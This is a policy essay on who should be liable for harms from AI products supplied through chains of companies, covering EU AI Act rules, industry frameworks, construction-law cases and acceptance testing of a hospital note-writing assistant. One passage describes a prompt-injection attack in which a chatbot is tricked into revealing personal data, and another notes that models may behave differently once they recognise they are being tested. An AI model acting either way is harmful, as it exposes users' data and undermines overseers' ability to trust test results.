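The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that some members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law, including the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei. Benifei also discussed the case for a new European approach on the podcast. One concern is that companies' experiments can harm outsiders before any product is on the market.

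Parliament's centrist majority split over AI liability rules in October 2026. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, for the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. That act lets regulators question and fine developers, but a fine does not compensate the person who was hurt.

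Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison supports her side less than it seems to, because a charger is a finished product and its maker resembles an application builder at least as much as a model developer. Existing law can sometimes hold the maker of a faulty part liable, but the comparison does not show that this maker should answer instead of the company whose name is on the charger.

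### Uses the developer did not plan for

Critics object that a developer cannot foresee what thousands of customers will do with its model. They add that the usual maximum dose of paracetamol may be unsafe for a patient with liver disease but is correct in a pharmacy lecture, and that the developer cannot retrain the model to withhold the figure from the patient without also making the lecture worse.

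Supporters can reply that the developer only has to foresee the kind of mistake, not the product in which it occurs. The developer knows that its model sometimes invents facts and that hospitals use such models, since OpenAI sells them one. The Future of Life Institute bill would attribute any harmful output to the model, whether or not anyone had foreseen it, but the injured person would still have to show that the model was defective. An invented dose could meet that test, but a true sentence that reached the wrong patient probably could not, and the product's builder would have to answer for it.

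This reply depends on whether a court can recognise a defective model. The bill lists factors for the court to consider, such as testing before release, warnings that builders can use and practical ways for people to override the model. It does not set a maximum acceptable rate of invented doses.

A narrower objection is about deliberate misuse. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" policy framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Like Ferguson's rule in the Rytr case, the framework would not excuse a developer whose model made up a dose.

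### Higher prices and withheld models

A developer that answers for every use may decide that some customers are not worth serving. The builder with 400 hospitals expects $200,000 a year in claims. If half of those claims come from facts the model invented, and the builder pays the developer $150,000 a year for the model, the developer would expect to pay out $100,000 of that revenue. It could raise its price, demand proof that the builder checks every dose, or stop serving hospitals.

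The economic argument is meant to produce the first two responses, because the price of the model would then reflect the harm it does. Refusing to serve hospitals is a loss if the product was better than what it replaced. Doctors who type their own notes late in the evening also make mistakes. The developer collects only a small part of the benefit of a good note, so making it pay for all the harm of a bad one could lead it to refuse customers even when serving them would do more good than harm.

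Several Republican senators at the September hearing feared a larger version of this problem. Roll Call reports that Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed that the US must not fall behind China. How far liability would slow developers depends on its size. Proposals confined to hacking or catastrophes would not affect most ordinary sales, but they would also leave most ordinary injuries to existing law.

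### Models that have left the developer's hands

The case for developer liability relies heavily on the developer's ability to fix a model for everyone at once, but the developer of an open-weight model gives up that ability when it releases the weights. That developer may also earn nothing from the companies that use the model.

Supporters reply that the developer still controls the decision to release. Before releasing a model, it can test how easily retraining removes the safeguards. Under the Future of Life Institute bill on catastrophes, the developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative within five years of release. Under the institute's product liability bill, a developer could not avoid being treated as the manufacturer by pointing to routine fine-tuning. It would have to prove that someone had changed the model in a way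 it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change was the proximate cause of the harm.

These rules give developers a reason to test before release, but they can place liability on someone other than the party that could most easily have prevented the harm. Suppose a small fine-tuner strips a safeguard from an open-weight model and a catastrophe follows. Under the catastrophe bill, the original developer would be strictly liable and could seek contribution only from other frontier developers. The fine-tuner would owe nothing unless some other law, such as negligence, applied. Yet the fine-tuner could have tested the retrained model. The original developer could have protected itself only by testing more thoroughly before release or by keeping the weights private, which would deny builders the advantages of an open model.

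## The view that each company should answer for what it controls

When a fine-tuner strips a safeguard from a model, the fine-tuner is the obvious company to blame. Supporters of this view would apply that reasoning to the whole product. The model developer would answer for the model, the database company for its records, and the builder for the software that joins them. No company would have to answer for work it could neither see nor change.

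A legal duty does little good if the company that bears it cannot carry it out, because that company can only pay, buy insurance or stop selling. A law ordering the hospital's builder to stop a hosted model from inventing doses would not change the model, because the builder cannot retrain it. The model's developer could not ensure that doctors read each note before signing, because it may not know that the hospital uses its model.

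Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warned that the companies, some of them small businesses, that sell directly to customers may lack the power or access to deal with every risk. One of his examples is a tool that checks X-rays for lung cancer and uses another company's voice-recognition model to transcribe doctors' comments. The tool's maker can improve how the tool reads X-rays, but probably only the voice model's supplier can fix the model's transcription errors.

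Calabresi's test gives this view some support, since the least-cost avoider differed across the four hospital failures. A rule that assigns responsibility to one company in advance will often assign it to the wrong one.

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software industry group BSA, points out that privacy law already works in a similar way. Many privacy laws separate companies that decide how and why to use personal data from companies that only handle it on their instructions, and give each group its own duties.

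### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. This is usually the application builder. The provider must manage the system's risks, reach an appropriate level of accuracy, keep logs, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

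Other companies can take over this role. Under *Article 25* of the Act, a distributor, an importer, a deployer (a company that uses the system) or any other company becomes the provider in three circumstances:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies may still divide the duties differently by contract.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
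3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that set a general office chatbot to screen job applicants would be an example.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must give the new provider information, technical access and other help. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

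Article 25 has a separate rule for AI used as a safety component in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. If the AI goes on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is the provider. This is close to the prime contractor's rule, because the manufacturer has to meet the provider's duties for a part that another company may have made.

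Finally, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open-source.

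Article 53 of the Act also requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give builders documentation, whether or not the finished product is high-risk. The documentation must help builders understand what the model can and cannot do, and help them comply with the Act. It must at least cover matters such as the model's intended tasks, the inputs it accepts and the type of data used in training, but it need not include error rates. Developers of open-weight models are exempt if they publish enough about the model under a free licence, unless the Act treats the model as a systemic risk. A fine-tuner that changes a model enough can become a model provider with duties of its own.

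### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, changed Article 25 but not Article 53. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later.

The changes make suppliers' duties more definite. An original provider that has to help a new one must now, where relevant, hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The Omnibus also added the words "AI model" to the rule on written agreements, making it clear that the rule covers model developers. Breaches of either duty can now lead to fines.

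None of this is urgent for suppliers, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Article 53, however, has applied since August 2, 2025.

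The hospital's assistant would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Its builder would then be the provider and have to make the whole assistant comply, including both models and the drug database. The suppliers would have to help, but Article 25 would not make them guarantee their components or reimburse the builder for a wrong dose. The Act is closer to the prime contractor's rule than the article's title, "Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain", suggests, because it makes one company responsible for the finished system. It also gives that company a right to information, which standard contracts with model developers often leave out.

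### Two industry schemes

Industry groups have proposed their own ways to divide responsibility, and a draft US federal contract clause from June 2026 sorts suppliers into four roles. The more detailed industry scheme is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved in May. It divides an AI product into five layers: the business that uses it, the information it handles, the application, the platform it runs on and the model. Companies then break each layer into components, with "exactly one accountable party per component".

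CoSAI illustrates this with a customer-service chatbot. An attacker types text that tricks the model into ignoring its instructions, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. The model developer is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting the weakness. The platform company is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate, and the builder for the filters and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The business using the chatbot had to decide which data the chatbot could reach. All four companies may have to answer for the same leak, each for the safeguards it alone controls.

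BSA sorts companies into three roles by what they know. Developers know how they made a model but not how others use it. Integrators, who build a model into an application, know what they changed. Deployers know how people use the product, and BSA considers them generally best placed to arrange human oversight and review the output. In its paper, BSA urges lawmakers to fit duties to these roles but does not list the duties.

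Neither scheme covers a product like the hospital's in detail, so the assignments below are inferences from their definitions.

| Failure | CoSAI | BSA |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript cut off | The builder | The builder, as integrator |
| Dose invented by the hosted model | The model developer for the model; the builder for the missing check | The developer for explaining the model's limits; the hospital for reviewing the note |
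| Safeguard lost in fine-tuning | Probably the fine-tuner, as a model provider | Probably the fine-tuner, as an integrator |
| Outdated maximum dose | The database company for the record; the builder for what its product retrieves | No role for a data supplier |

The two schemes assign responsibility identically only for the cut-off transcript, which was never in dispute. BSA's roles move part of the responsibility for the invented dose to the hospital, which bought the assistant to save its doctors time. BSA's members sell software to customers like the hospital, so they have an interest in that result.

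Who answers for the lost safeguard depends on how each role is defined. CoSAI's definition of a model provider includes companies that significantly modify a model and distribute it. But its table of duties makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning without specifying whether that means the original developer or the company that retrained the model. BSA mentions fine-tuning only as something an integrator may do before building the model into an application, and the hospital's fine-tuner builds no application. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) avoids this problem by giving fine-tuners their own category.

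The outdated dose is a problem for CoSAI too, because its division of responsibility doesn't settle who should pay the patient. It makes data providers responsible for the quality of what they supply, but for a finished application it makes the builder accountable for retrieved documents. Both assignments are sensible, because the database company should keep its records current and the builder should check what it retrieves.

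CoSAI does not always follow its principle of one accountable party. In its list of evidence that companies should keep, three of the five layers have two accountable parties, and builders share accountability with agent suppliers when agents work largely unsupervised. The framework also sets no consequences for failure and leaves liability to law and contracts. It could help the hospital's suppliers decide who repairs what after an incident, but a patient could not use it to claim compensation.

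### Harms that arise between companies

Dividing responsibility by component assumes that somebody can see all the components. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh questioned this in their 2023 paper *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, using the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, but little about the companies beyond them. If harm arises from how distant parts interact, every company may be able to show that its own part worked.

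Suppose the hospital's drug database gets its figures from another firm. The firm has always listed the largest single dose of each drug but now switches to the largest daily total. The database company copies the new numbers, and the builder's software passes them on. The hosted model, still instructed to treat them as single doses, writes a whole day's dose into a note as one dose. The firm's figures are correct, the model followed its instructions, and the builder has never heard of the firm.

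Supporters of divided responsibility can reply that the connections between components are also a component, one that belongs to the builder. CoSAI makes the builder accountable for data connections. The hospital would then have someone to turn to, but the builder would answer for a change it had no way of knowing about, which would bring back much of the rule this view was meant to replace.

In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, an analysis for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) finds the same problem in Article 25. A builder cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. The supplier may not know about the builder either, particularly when an agent finds a search engine or other web service while running. Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible in such cases.

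Gardhouse and colleagues see a more basic mismatch between the AI Act and AI agents. They argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and distinct roles for the companies involved. Those assumptions may hold for a conventional product, but all of them are harder to maintain for agents that act and adapt by themselves.

### Whether contracts and disclosure can close the gaps

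Supporters' best reply is that companies can pass information along the chain even if none of them sees all of it. Schnurr proposes that the builder make agreements only with its direct suppliers, each of which would collect what it needs from its own suppliers. In the example, the firm would tell the database company about the new figures, and the database company would tell the builder.

Suppliers have to send some information without being asked, because a builder cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. After an accident, the builder would ask for specific records, such as logs of what the hosted model received and returned. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, exchanging sensitive information under confidentiality agreements and showing the most sensitive material only to regulators or a trusted third party. Suppliers could also warn builders about serious incidents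 in other products that use the same component.

This would work well for faults that a supplier already knows about. If the model's developer had disclosed that its model tends to fill in missing doses, the builder would have had a clear reason to compare every dose with the transcript. An agreement could also have required the fine-tuner to repeat the original safety tests. Disclosure would not have prevented the cut-off transcript, because the builder caused that failure itself.

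The law does not yet require information to be passed along the whole supply chain. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 largely does not cover the duties of a supplier's own suppliers, so the firm behind the database would have to pass on the change only if its contract required it. The rule on written agreements is also hard to apply to the hospital's open-weight model because, read literally, it requires an agreement with a developer that does not know the hospital's product exists. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, which is more practical but would leave the builder with only the information the developer has published.

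Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. That protects a small software company from duties it never expected. It could also let a large model developer keep selling to builders in sensitive fields while its standard terms forbid those uses, leaving each builder to prove what the developer knew. CERRE's series of papers had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from narrower duties. Schnurr's argument for limits is still reasonable, since a supplier with thousands of customers could receive more requests than it can answer, which might delay urgent ones.

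Even complete records may not settle who is responsible. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not which company is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company. This would help with agents that operate across companies, but only if the services those agents interact with also took part.

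Suppliers cannot disclose in advance a fault that appears only when their parts are combined with other companies' parts. Schnurr notes that several agents working together may behave in ways that none of them does alone, so assessing the risk usually requires analyzing the whole system. Somebody has to test the assembled product, and the builder is usually the only company with all the parts. If the product is an agent that picks its tools while running, even the builder may not have all the parts before the hospital starts using it.

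## Whether a general-purpose model can be specified and inspected like subcontracted work

Whoever tests an assembled product needs a specification to test it against. Much of the disagreement over AI products depends on whether anyone can write a useful specification for a general-purpose model. Making the product's builder answer for a model seems fair if the builder can specify and test it, but is much harder to defend if only the model's developer can judge it, or if nobody can.

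### What a specification does

Suppose a contractor orders concrete for a school's foundations and specifies that it must withstand 4,000 pounds per square inch after 28 days. A laboratory crushes samples from each pour, and they break at 3,200. The concrete is clearly defective because it falls short of the strength specified in the order. The contractor can refuse it. Because the supplier agreed to that strength, the contractor can also make the supplier pay, unless the supplier shows that the contractor's crew added water on site.

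The hosted model invented a dose in the hospital's note. The builder considers this an error, but the developer can reply that it never promised a model that leaves missing doses blank. The builder therefore has no agreed number or other standard by which to reject the model or claim its money back.

A design specification tells the supplier what materials to use and how to put them together. A performance specification states the result and leaves at least some of the design to the supplier. The difference often determines who is liable, as two English cases in *Fitness for purpose terms implied by common law* show. In *Cammell Laird v Manganese Bronze* (1934), a manufacturer made a ship's propeller to detailed requirements that left only the thickness of the blades open. The propeller was too noisy for the ship to get the classification its owner wanted, and the manufacturer was liable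 because it had chosen the thickness. In *Lynch v Thorne* (1956), the specification for a house called for nine-inch walls with no outer coating. Rain came through within days of the buyer moving in. The builder was not liable, because it could not have kept the rain out without departing from the specification.

### Who answers for faulty plans

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A six-foot sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans required him to move a section of it and specified the dimensions, materials and new location. He followed the plans, and the government accepted the section. About a year later, heavy rain fell at high tide, and the sewer burst and flooded the excavation. A dam in a connecting sewer, which was not shown on the plans, had diverted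 most of the water into the six-foot sewer. Neither Spearin nor the officials in charge knew about the dam, but the officials knew that sewers there had overflowed before and had not told him.

Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to continue unless the government took responsibility, and after 15 months of fruitless letters the Navy cancelled the contract. The U.S. Supreme Court held that by prescribing the sewer in such detail, the government had implicitly warranted that it would be adequate. Spearin's contract required him to examine the site and check the plans, but not to judge whether the design would work. The government had to pay him $141,180.86, including $60,000 in lost profit.

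Courts in virtually every US state have since endorsed this rule, according to *A New Twist* (2021), a column from the American Society of Civil Engineers. The column discusses a case where a contractor was itself liable to its subcontractor under the rule, so the rule can also apply further down the contracting chain.

In the hospital example, the rule would help a company that followed someone else's faulty instructions. If the hospital had insisted on cutting transcripts off at 20 minutes to save money, the builder would have a good defense against the complaint about the missing allergy. If the builder had chosen the finished summaries and told the fine-tuner to train on exactly those, the fine-tuner could argue that the builder's plan removed the safeguard.

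The rule is much less useful for dividing responsibility between the builder and the hosted model's developer. Nobody gave the developer a plan to follow or required the builder to use the model. Choosing the model was the builder's design decision, much as choosing the thickness of the blades was the propeller manufacturer's.

Customers often supply only part of a design, and the law is less settled in those cases. Wilson (2025), the lawyer for the petitioner in a construction dispute, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the government also warrants a "concept design", an outline that the contractor must complete. A similar question would arise if a hospital named a model and sketched how the notes should look but left the rest to the builder.

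### Two House of Lords cases about chosen suppliers

Contractors sometimes have to use a part the customer has picked. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided two appeals about this in 1968.

In *Young and Marten v McManus Childs*, a housebuilder told its roofing contractor to use a particular tile, which only one manufacturer made. The tiles had a manufacturing defect and soon began to disintegrate. The House of Lords held that the contractor had not promised that this type of tile would suit the houses, because the housebuilder had chosen it. But the contractor had promised tiles of good quality, so it was liable for the defect even though no reasonable inspection would have revealed it.

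Lord Wilberforce conceded that this made the tile supplier an insurer against defects it could neither prevent nor know about. His justification, quoted by the legal software company Alexi, was that a supplier can protect itself by demanding the same promise from its own supplier. Each buyer along the chain can do the same, until the cost reaches whoever caused the defect, normally the manufacturer.

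*Gloucestershire County Council v Richardson* had the opposite outcome. The council's architect chose a supplier of concrete columns and instructed the contractor to order from it, on terms that limited the supplier's liability for defects. The contractor had no right to object. The columns had hidden manufacturing defects, and the House of Lords held that the contractor was not liable for them. The council had arranged a purchase that left the contractor without full recourse against the supplier, so it would have been unreasonable to treat the contractor as having guaranteed the columns.

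The Supreme Court of Ireland applied both decisions in *Norta Wallpapers v John Sisk Ltd* (1977). A company that wanted a factory chose a roofing firm and its ready-made roof design before hiring the main contractor. The roof leaked, and an arbitrator attributed 85 percent of the problem to the design of the roof lights. The contractor had to answer for poor materials and workmanship but not for the design, because it had been given no chance to judge whether the roof was suitable. Judge Henchy explained that a contractor is usually held liable because it can recover its losses from the subcontractor. The roofing firm had agreed to cover this contractor's losses, but that was not enough to make the contractor answer for a design it had no say in.

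### What the cases imply for a builder on standard terms

*Richardson* helps the builder of the hospital's assistant less than it might seem to. The builder also had to accept a supplier's limited terms, but in *Richardson* the customer imposed the supplier and the terms, and the hospital imposed neither. The builder picked the hosted model, and even if every developer offers similar terms, the hospital may not know that. The builder is therefore closer to the roofing firm in *Young and Marten*, and in one respect its position is worse. Because the builder chose the model, the hospital can say it relied on the builder's judgement about the model's suitability as well as its quality.

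The result could be different if the hospital already had an agreement with a model developer and required the assistant to use that developer's model. The builder could then argue that it had no choice of model and no way to recover its losses, while still answering for its own software. The builder should raise this before it signs. Gould, a construction lawyer, notes that main contractors may agree to some subcontracted work only if their own risk is limited.

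A builder that chose freely but could not have obtained a better warranty from anyone falls between these two situations. Lord Wilberforce's justification is weak here, because responsibility does not pass from the builder back to the company that caused the defect. The builder's best protection is probably to show the hospital the developer's terms. A hospital that reads them and goes ahead can hardly say later that it expected the builder to guarantee the model without limits. If the builder does not disclose the terms, it is much easier to conclude that the builder accepted the risk.

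The distinction between quality and suitability is also hard to apply to models. A tile that crumbles is bad on any roof, but another batch of the same tile may be fine. Every copy of a model has the same tendency to fill in a missing dose, so the fault is more like a poor design than a bad batch. The tendency may even be useful to someone writing fiction. If a hospital had insisted on this model, a court that saw invented doses as a matter of suitability would probably excuse the builder, but one that saw them as a matter of basic quality might not. Henchy faced the same problem with the leaking roof, which he thought was perhaps unfit for any ordinary roof's purpose. He avoided the problem by asking only whether a warranty would be reasonable.

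These cases concern terms that courts read into a contract when the parties have not written their own. A clear written promise or exclusion would normally take precedence over these terms. The cases also concern physical materials, whereas a court might treat access to a hosted model as a service. For work and services, the usual implied promise is only to take proper care.

### Why a general-purpose model is hard to specify

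The hosted model existed before the builder thought of its product. The model's developer could not have written a requirement about missing doses for this hospital, and the builder had no part in deciding how to train the model. Manufacturers also make bolts and pumps before they know who will buy them. But a pump has one job, so its manufacturer can state how much water it moves at a given pressure, and an engineer can use those figures to determine whether it is suitable.

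Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast general-purpose models with AI made for one task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. A test of the loan system has an obvious target, which is whether its predictions came true. The test's scope is limited because every input is a loan application, and other testers can repeat it with the same data and expect the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task, so tests of it lack these features.

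A general-purpose model has no such target, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning or understanding language, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". A builder could learn something about the model's knowledge of drugs from a high score on a medical exam, but little about what the model does when a doctor forgets to mention a dose.

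The paper recommends regulating uses instead of models, which suggests a similar approach to contracts. Once the builder puts the model into a note-writing assistant, it has a specific task, and that supplies much of what a specification for the model lacked. The inputs are all consultations, and testers can compare the note with a recording of what the doctor said. A specification for the assistant is therefore much more realistic than one for the model.

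Developers' documents typically describe the tests the developer ran and the scores the model got, without any promise about future output. OpenAI promises to match its documentation. If that documentation stated that a model invents a dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes, the promise would amount to a performance warranty. When the documentation gives only benchmark scores, the builder has very little to enforce.

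Agents that find their own tools while running are an even harder case, because nobody can specify each tool in advance or inspect it on delivery. A builder can partly solve this by limiting the agent to a fixed list of approved tools. The agent will then lose some of the abilities that made it attractive, but the builder will know which tools its product can use.

### A performance specification for the hospital's assistant

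How far could the builder get by writing its own performance specification? For the invented dose, it might read as follows:

1. This requirement applies to adult outpatient visits in English, lasting up to an hour, in which the doctor names a drug without giving a dose.
2. The draft note must leave the dose blank and flag the gap. Any dose that the doctor did not say counts as an error, even if it happens to be the usual one.
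3. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these visits may lead to an error.
4. The hospital will pick 2,995 such visits at random from recordings that the builder has never seen. Pharmacists will compare each draft with its recording, and the assistant passes if they find no errors.
5. If the assistant fails, the hospital may reject it. The builder may correct the fault and repeat the test once, with 2,995 new visits.

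The number 2,995 comes from the following calculation. If the assistant makes an error in a proportion *p* of visits, the chance that *n* visits in a row contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the hospital needs this chance to be 5 percent or less for any assistant that breaches the limit. So *n* has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 divided by *p*. The last column of the table assumes a pharmacist spends three minutes on each visit.

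| Error limit | Error-free visits needed | Pharmacists' time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | About 15,000 hours |

If the builder's 400 hospitals each have 50 such visits a day, an assistant just inside a limit of 1 in 1,000 could invent almost 20 doses a day, and the hospitals would be relying on doctors to notice them. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would reduce that to about two a day, but testing would cost ten times as much.

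Finding the visits may be harder than reviewing them. If the doctor leaves out a dose in 5 percent of visits, someone has to search about 59,900 recordings to find 2,995 suitable ones. The builder could write artificial transcripts much more cheaply, but they would lack the interruptions and half-finished sentences that probably cause some of the errors.

The test also often fails good products. An assistant that makes one error in 2,000 visits, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 22 percent of the time. Allowing one error in a larger sample of about 4,740 visits would raise its chances to 31 percent. Giving the builder unlimited attempts would make the test too easy to pass. An assistant exactly at the limit passes about 5 percent of the time, so it has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The sample specification therefore allows only one repeat.

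The assistant can work badly for one group of patients even if its average error rate is low. Suppose 1 percent of the 2,995 test visits, or about 30, involve a patient with a strong regional accent. Even if all 30 are error-free, they rule out only an error rate above roughly 9.5 percent for those patients. A hospital that wants to know how well the assistant works for them has to test it on them separately and accept a weaker limit or a larger sample.

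A program could compare the numbers in a note with the transcript far faster than a pharmacist could. If the builder has a reliable one, it should build it into the assistant, where it can check every note. The acceptance test then has to find the errors that the program misses, and people have to do most of that work.

A laboratory has to test every pour of concrete because pours differ, but one test of the assistant counts for every hospital that uses the same version in the same way, until someone changes it. However, the assistant's output can vary from run to run, so a visit that produced a correct note in the test may produce a wrong one later. Acceptance tests are also less reliable for models that can recognise when they are being tested, because those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

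### What the specification leaves out

The sample covers one of the four failures. The builder would need separate requirements for allergies mentioned late in a visit, advice in the patient's summary that no doctor gave, and maximum doses that differ from an official source. It can write these now because the failures have already been described. A specification written beforehand might well have omitted the blood thinner. Building codes and trade standards cover many things a customer forgets to ask for, but builders of AI products have far fewer such standards to rely on.

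Experts may also disagree when they judge some qualities. Two doctors may differ on whether a summary gives too much weight to a minor symptom, whereas pharmacists will nearly always agree on whether a doctor said "five milligrams". The hospital can ask several doctors to score each summary and require a minimum average score. This requirement is usable, but a summary can meet it and still mislead a patient.

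The larger gap is between the builder and its suppliers. The sample specification defines a defect and lets the hospital reject the assistant, but it does not bind the hosted model's developer, which never agreed to it. If the assistant fails because of the model, the builder learns something useful about the model but gains no right to a better one.

The other suppliers are easier to bind, and doing so needs no new technology or new kind of contract. The database company could promise to update each maximum dose within seven days of a change to the official figure, and anyone could check whether it had done so. The builder could give the fine-tuner 500 questions that the original model referred to a clinician, and require the retrained model to refer all of them too.

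A developer could also make a limited promise about a hosted model, for example that a particular version with particular instructions will leave the dose blank in a shared set of test cases. Nothing in the way models work prevents this. The promise would not cover the builder's own changes, and a developer with thousands of customers would not want to negotiate a test set with each, though a large buyer might get one. So specifying a model is hard partly for technical reasons and partly because of what developers are willing to sign. Industries that routinely buy parts made for general sale, such as nuclear power, have had to find ways to accept them without such a promise.

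### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the hosted model, tested alone, almost always leaves a missing dose blank. The builder's note template, also tested alone, correctly rejects any prescription with an empty dose field, because the hospital's pharmacy needs complete prescriptions. When the builder joins the two, the template sends the incomplete note back to the model with an instruction to complete it. The model then supplies a dose, even though each part did what its test required.

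Neumann and Singh argue that current methods of checking AI are poorly suited to such failures. Most checks examine either a model's abilities or a finished application's output. A check of the model would miss this fault because the template is not part of the model. A check of the whole assistant might find the invented dose but would not reveal that the template had prompted it. The parts between the model and the finished application include instructions, filters, search systems and stored user preferences, and each can strengthen, weaken or cancel another's effect. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens, although it cites evidence that performance declines when small models work one after another.

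Building contractors also face this problem, so somebody has to run the pumps and pipework together before the owner takes over. The equivalent here is testing the whole assistant, which is enough for the hospital because it only needs to know whether the notes are right. A builder that wants to recover money from a supplier also has to find the cause, by repeating the failed case while changing one part at a time. In this example, either a different template or a different model would prevent the error, so the builder and the developer could each blame the other's part.

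The number of combinations grows quickly. If four components each have three possible versions or settings, there are 81 combinations, and testing each on 2,995 visits would take 242,595 reviews. An agent that can use any of 20 tools at each of three steps has 8,000 possible sequences. Nobody will test all of these to the same standard. The practical answer is to sell one or a few fixed combinations and test those, which again gives up some flexibility. For products that keep their flexibility, Neumann and Singh call for methods that trace how data changes as it passes between components, and for tests across different configurations.

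### What suppliers disclose

A builder that cannot inspect a model might rely on what the developer publishes about it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored major developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclosed about their models and business practices. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release. The 2025 edition changed some criteria and added companies, so the drop does not necessarily mean each developer became more secretive.

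These scores measure how much a developer discloses, not how safe its model is. A developer could disclose a lot about its data and electricity use without measuring how its model handles a missing dose, and a developer with a low score might share its test results privately with large customers. Still, a small builder is unlikely to get such private access, so a low score means it has little to go on beyond its own tests.

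Disclosure about agents is worse on safety testing, which matters most for inspection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined public information about 30 widely used agents. It found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Many of these agents are finished products, so their sellers are in the prime contractor's position. Customers therefore often can't get safety information from builders, just as builders fail to get it from model developers, even when the builder could have tested the product.

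### Whether outside auditors could inspect for the builder

An independent auditor could in principle see what a builder cannot. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies also agreed to set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

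If the audits follow those standards, they will mainly examine how a developer manages risk, such as who can approve a release and whether the company investigates incidents. Similarly, auditing a cement factory's quality system makes bad cement less likely but does not establish that a particular delivery suits a particular foundation. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run the tests described in its documents, which would be valuable to a builder that cannot check this itself, but the auditor would have no reason to test what the model does with this hospital's transcripts.

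Builders would also need to see the audit results. A certificate that a developer has adequate controls would help a builder choose between developers, but the builder could design its own checks better with a list of known faults and error rates. A builder with enough bargaining power could ask for the relevant parts of the audit report under a confidentiality agreement. Even then, it would have to test the assembled assistant itself, because the audit would not cover the fine-tuner or the drug database, or catch a template that sends incomplete notes back to the model.

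## How nuclear plants, cars and medical devices accept parts not made for them

A nuclear power plant uses many relays, valves and bolts from manufacturers that sell mostly to ordinary factories. Those manufacturers did not work to the plant's specification, and few would agree to answer for a reactor accident. Carmakers have a similar problem with microchips, as do makers of medical devices with operating systems and other bought-in software. All three industries use such parts routinely, and the company that builds a part into its product usually has to show that the part is safe. So the prime contractor's rule could still apply to the hospital's assistant, even though nobody made the hosted model for it. But these industries have procedures for checking such parts, which a builder may not be able to carry out on a model.

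### Nuclear plants: commercial-grade dedication

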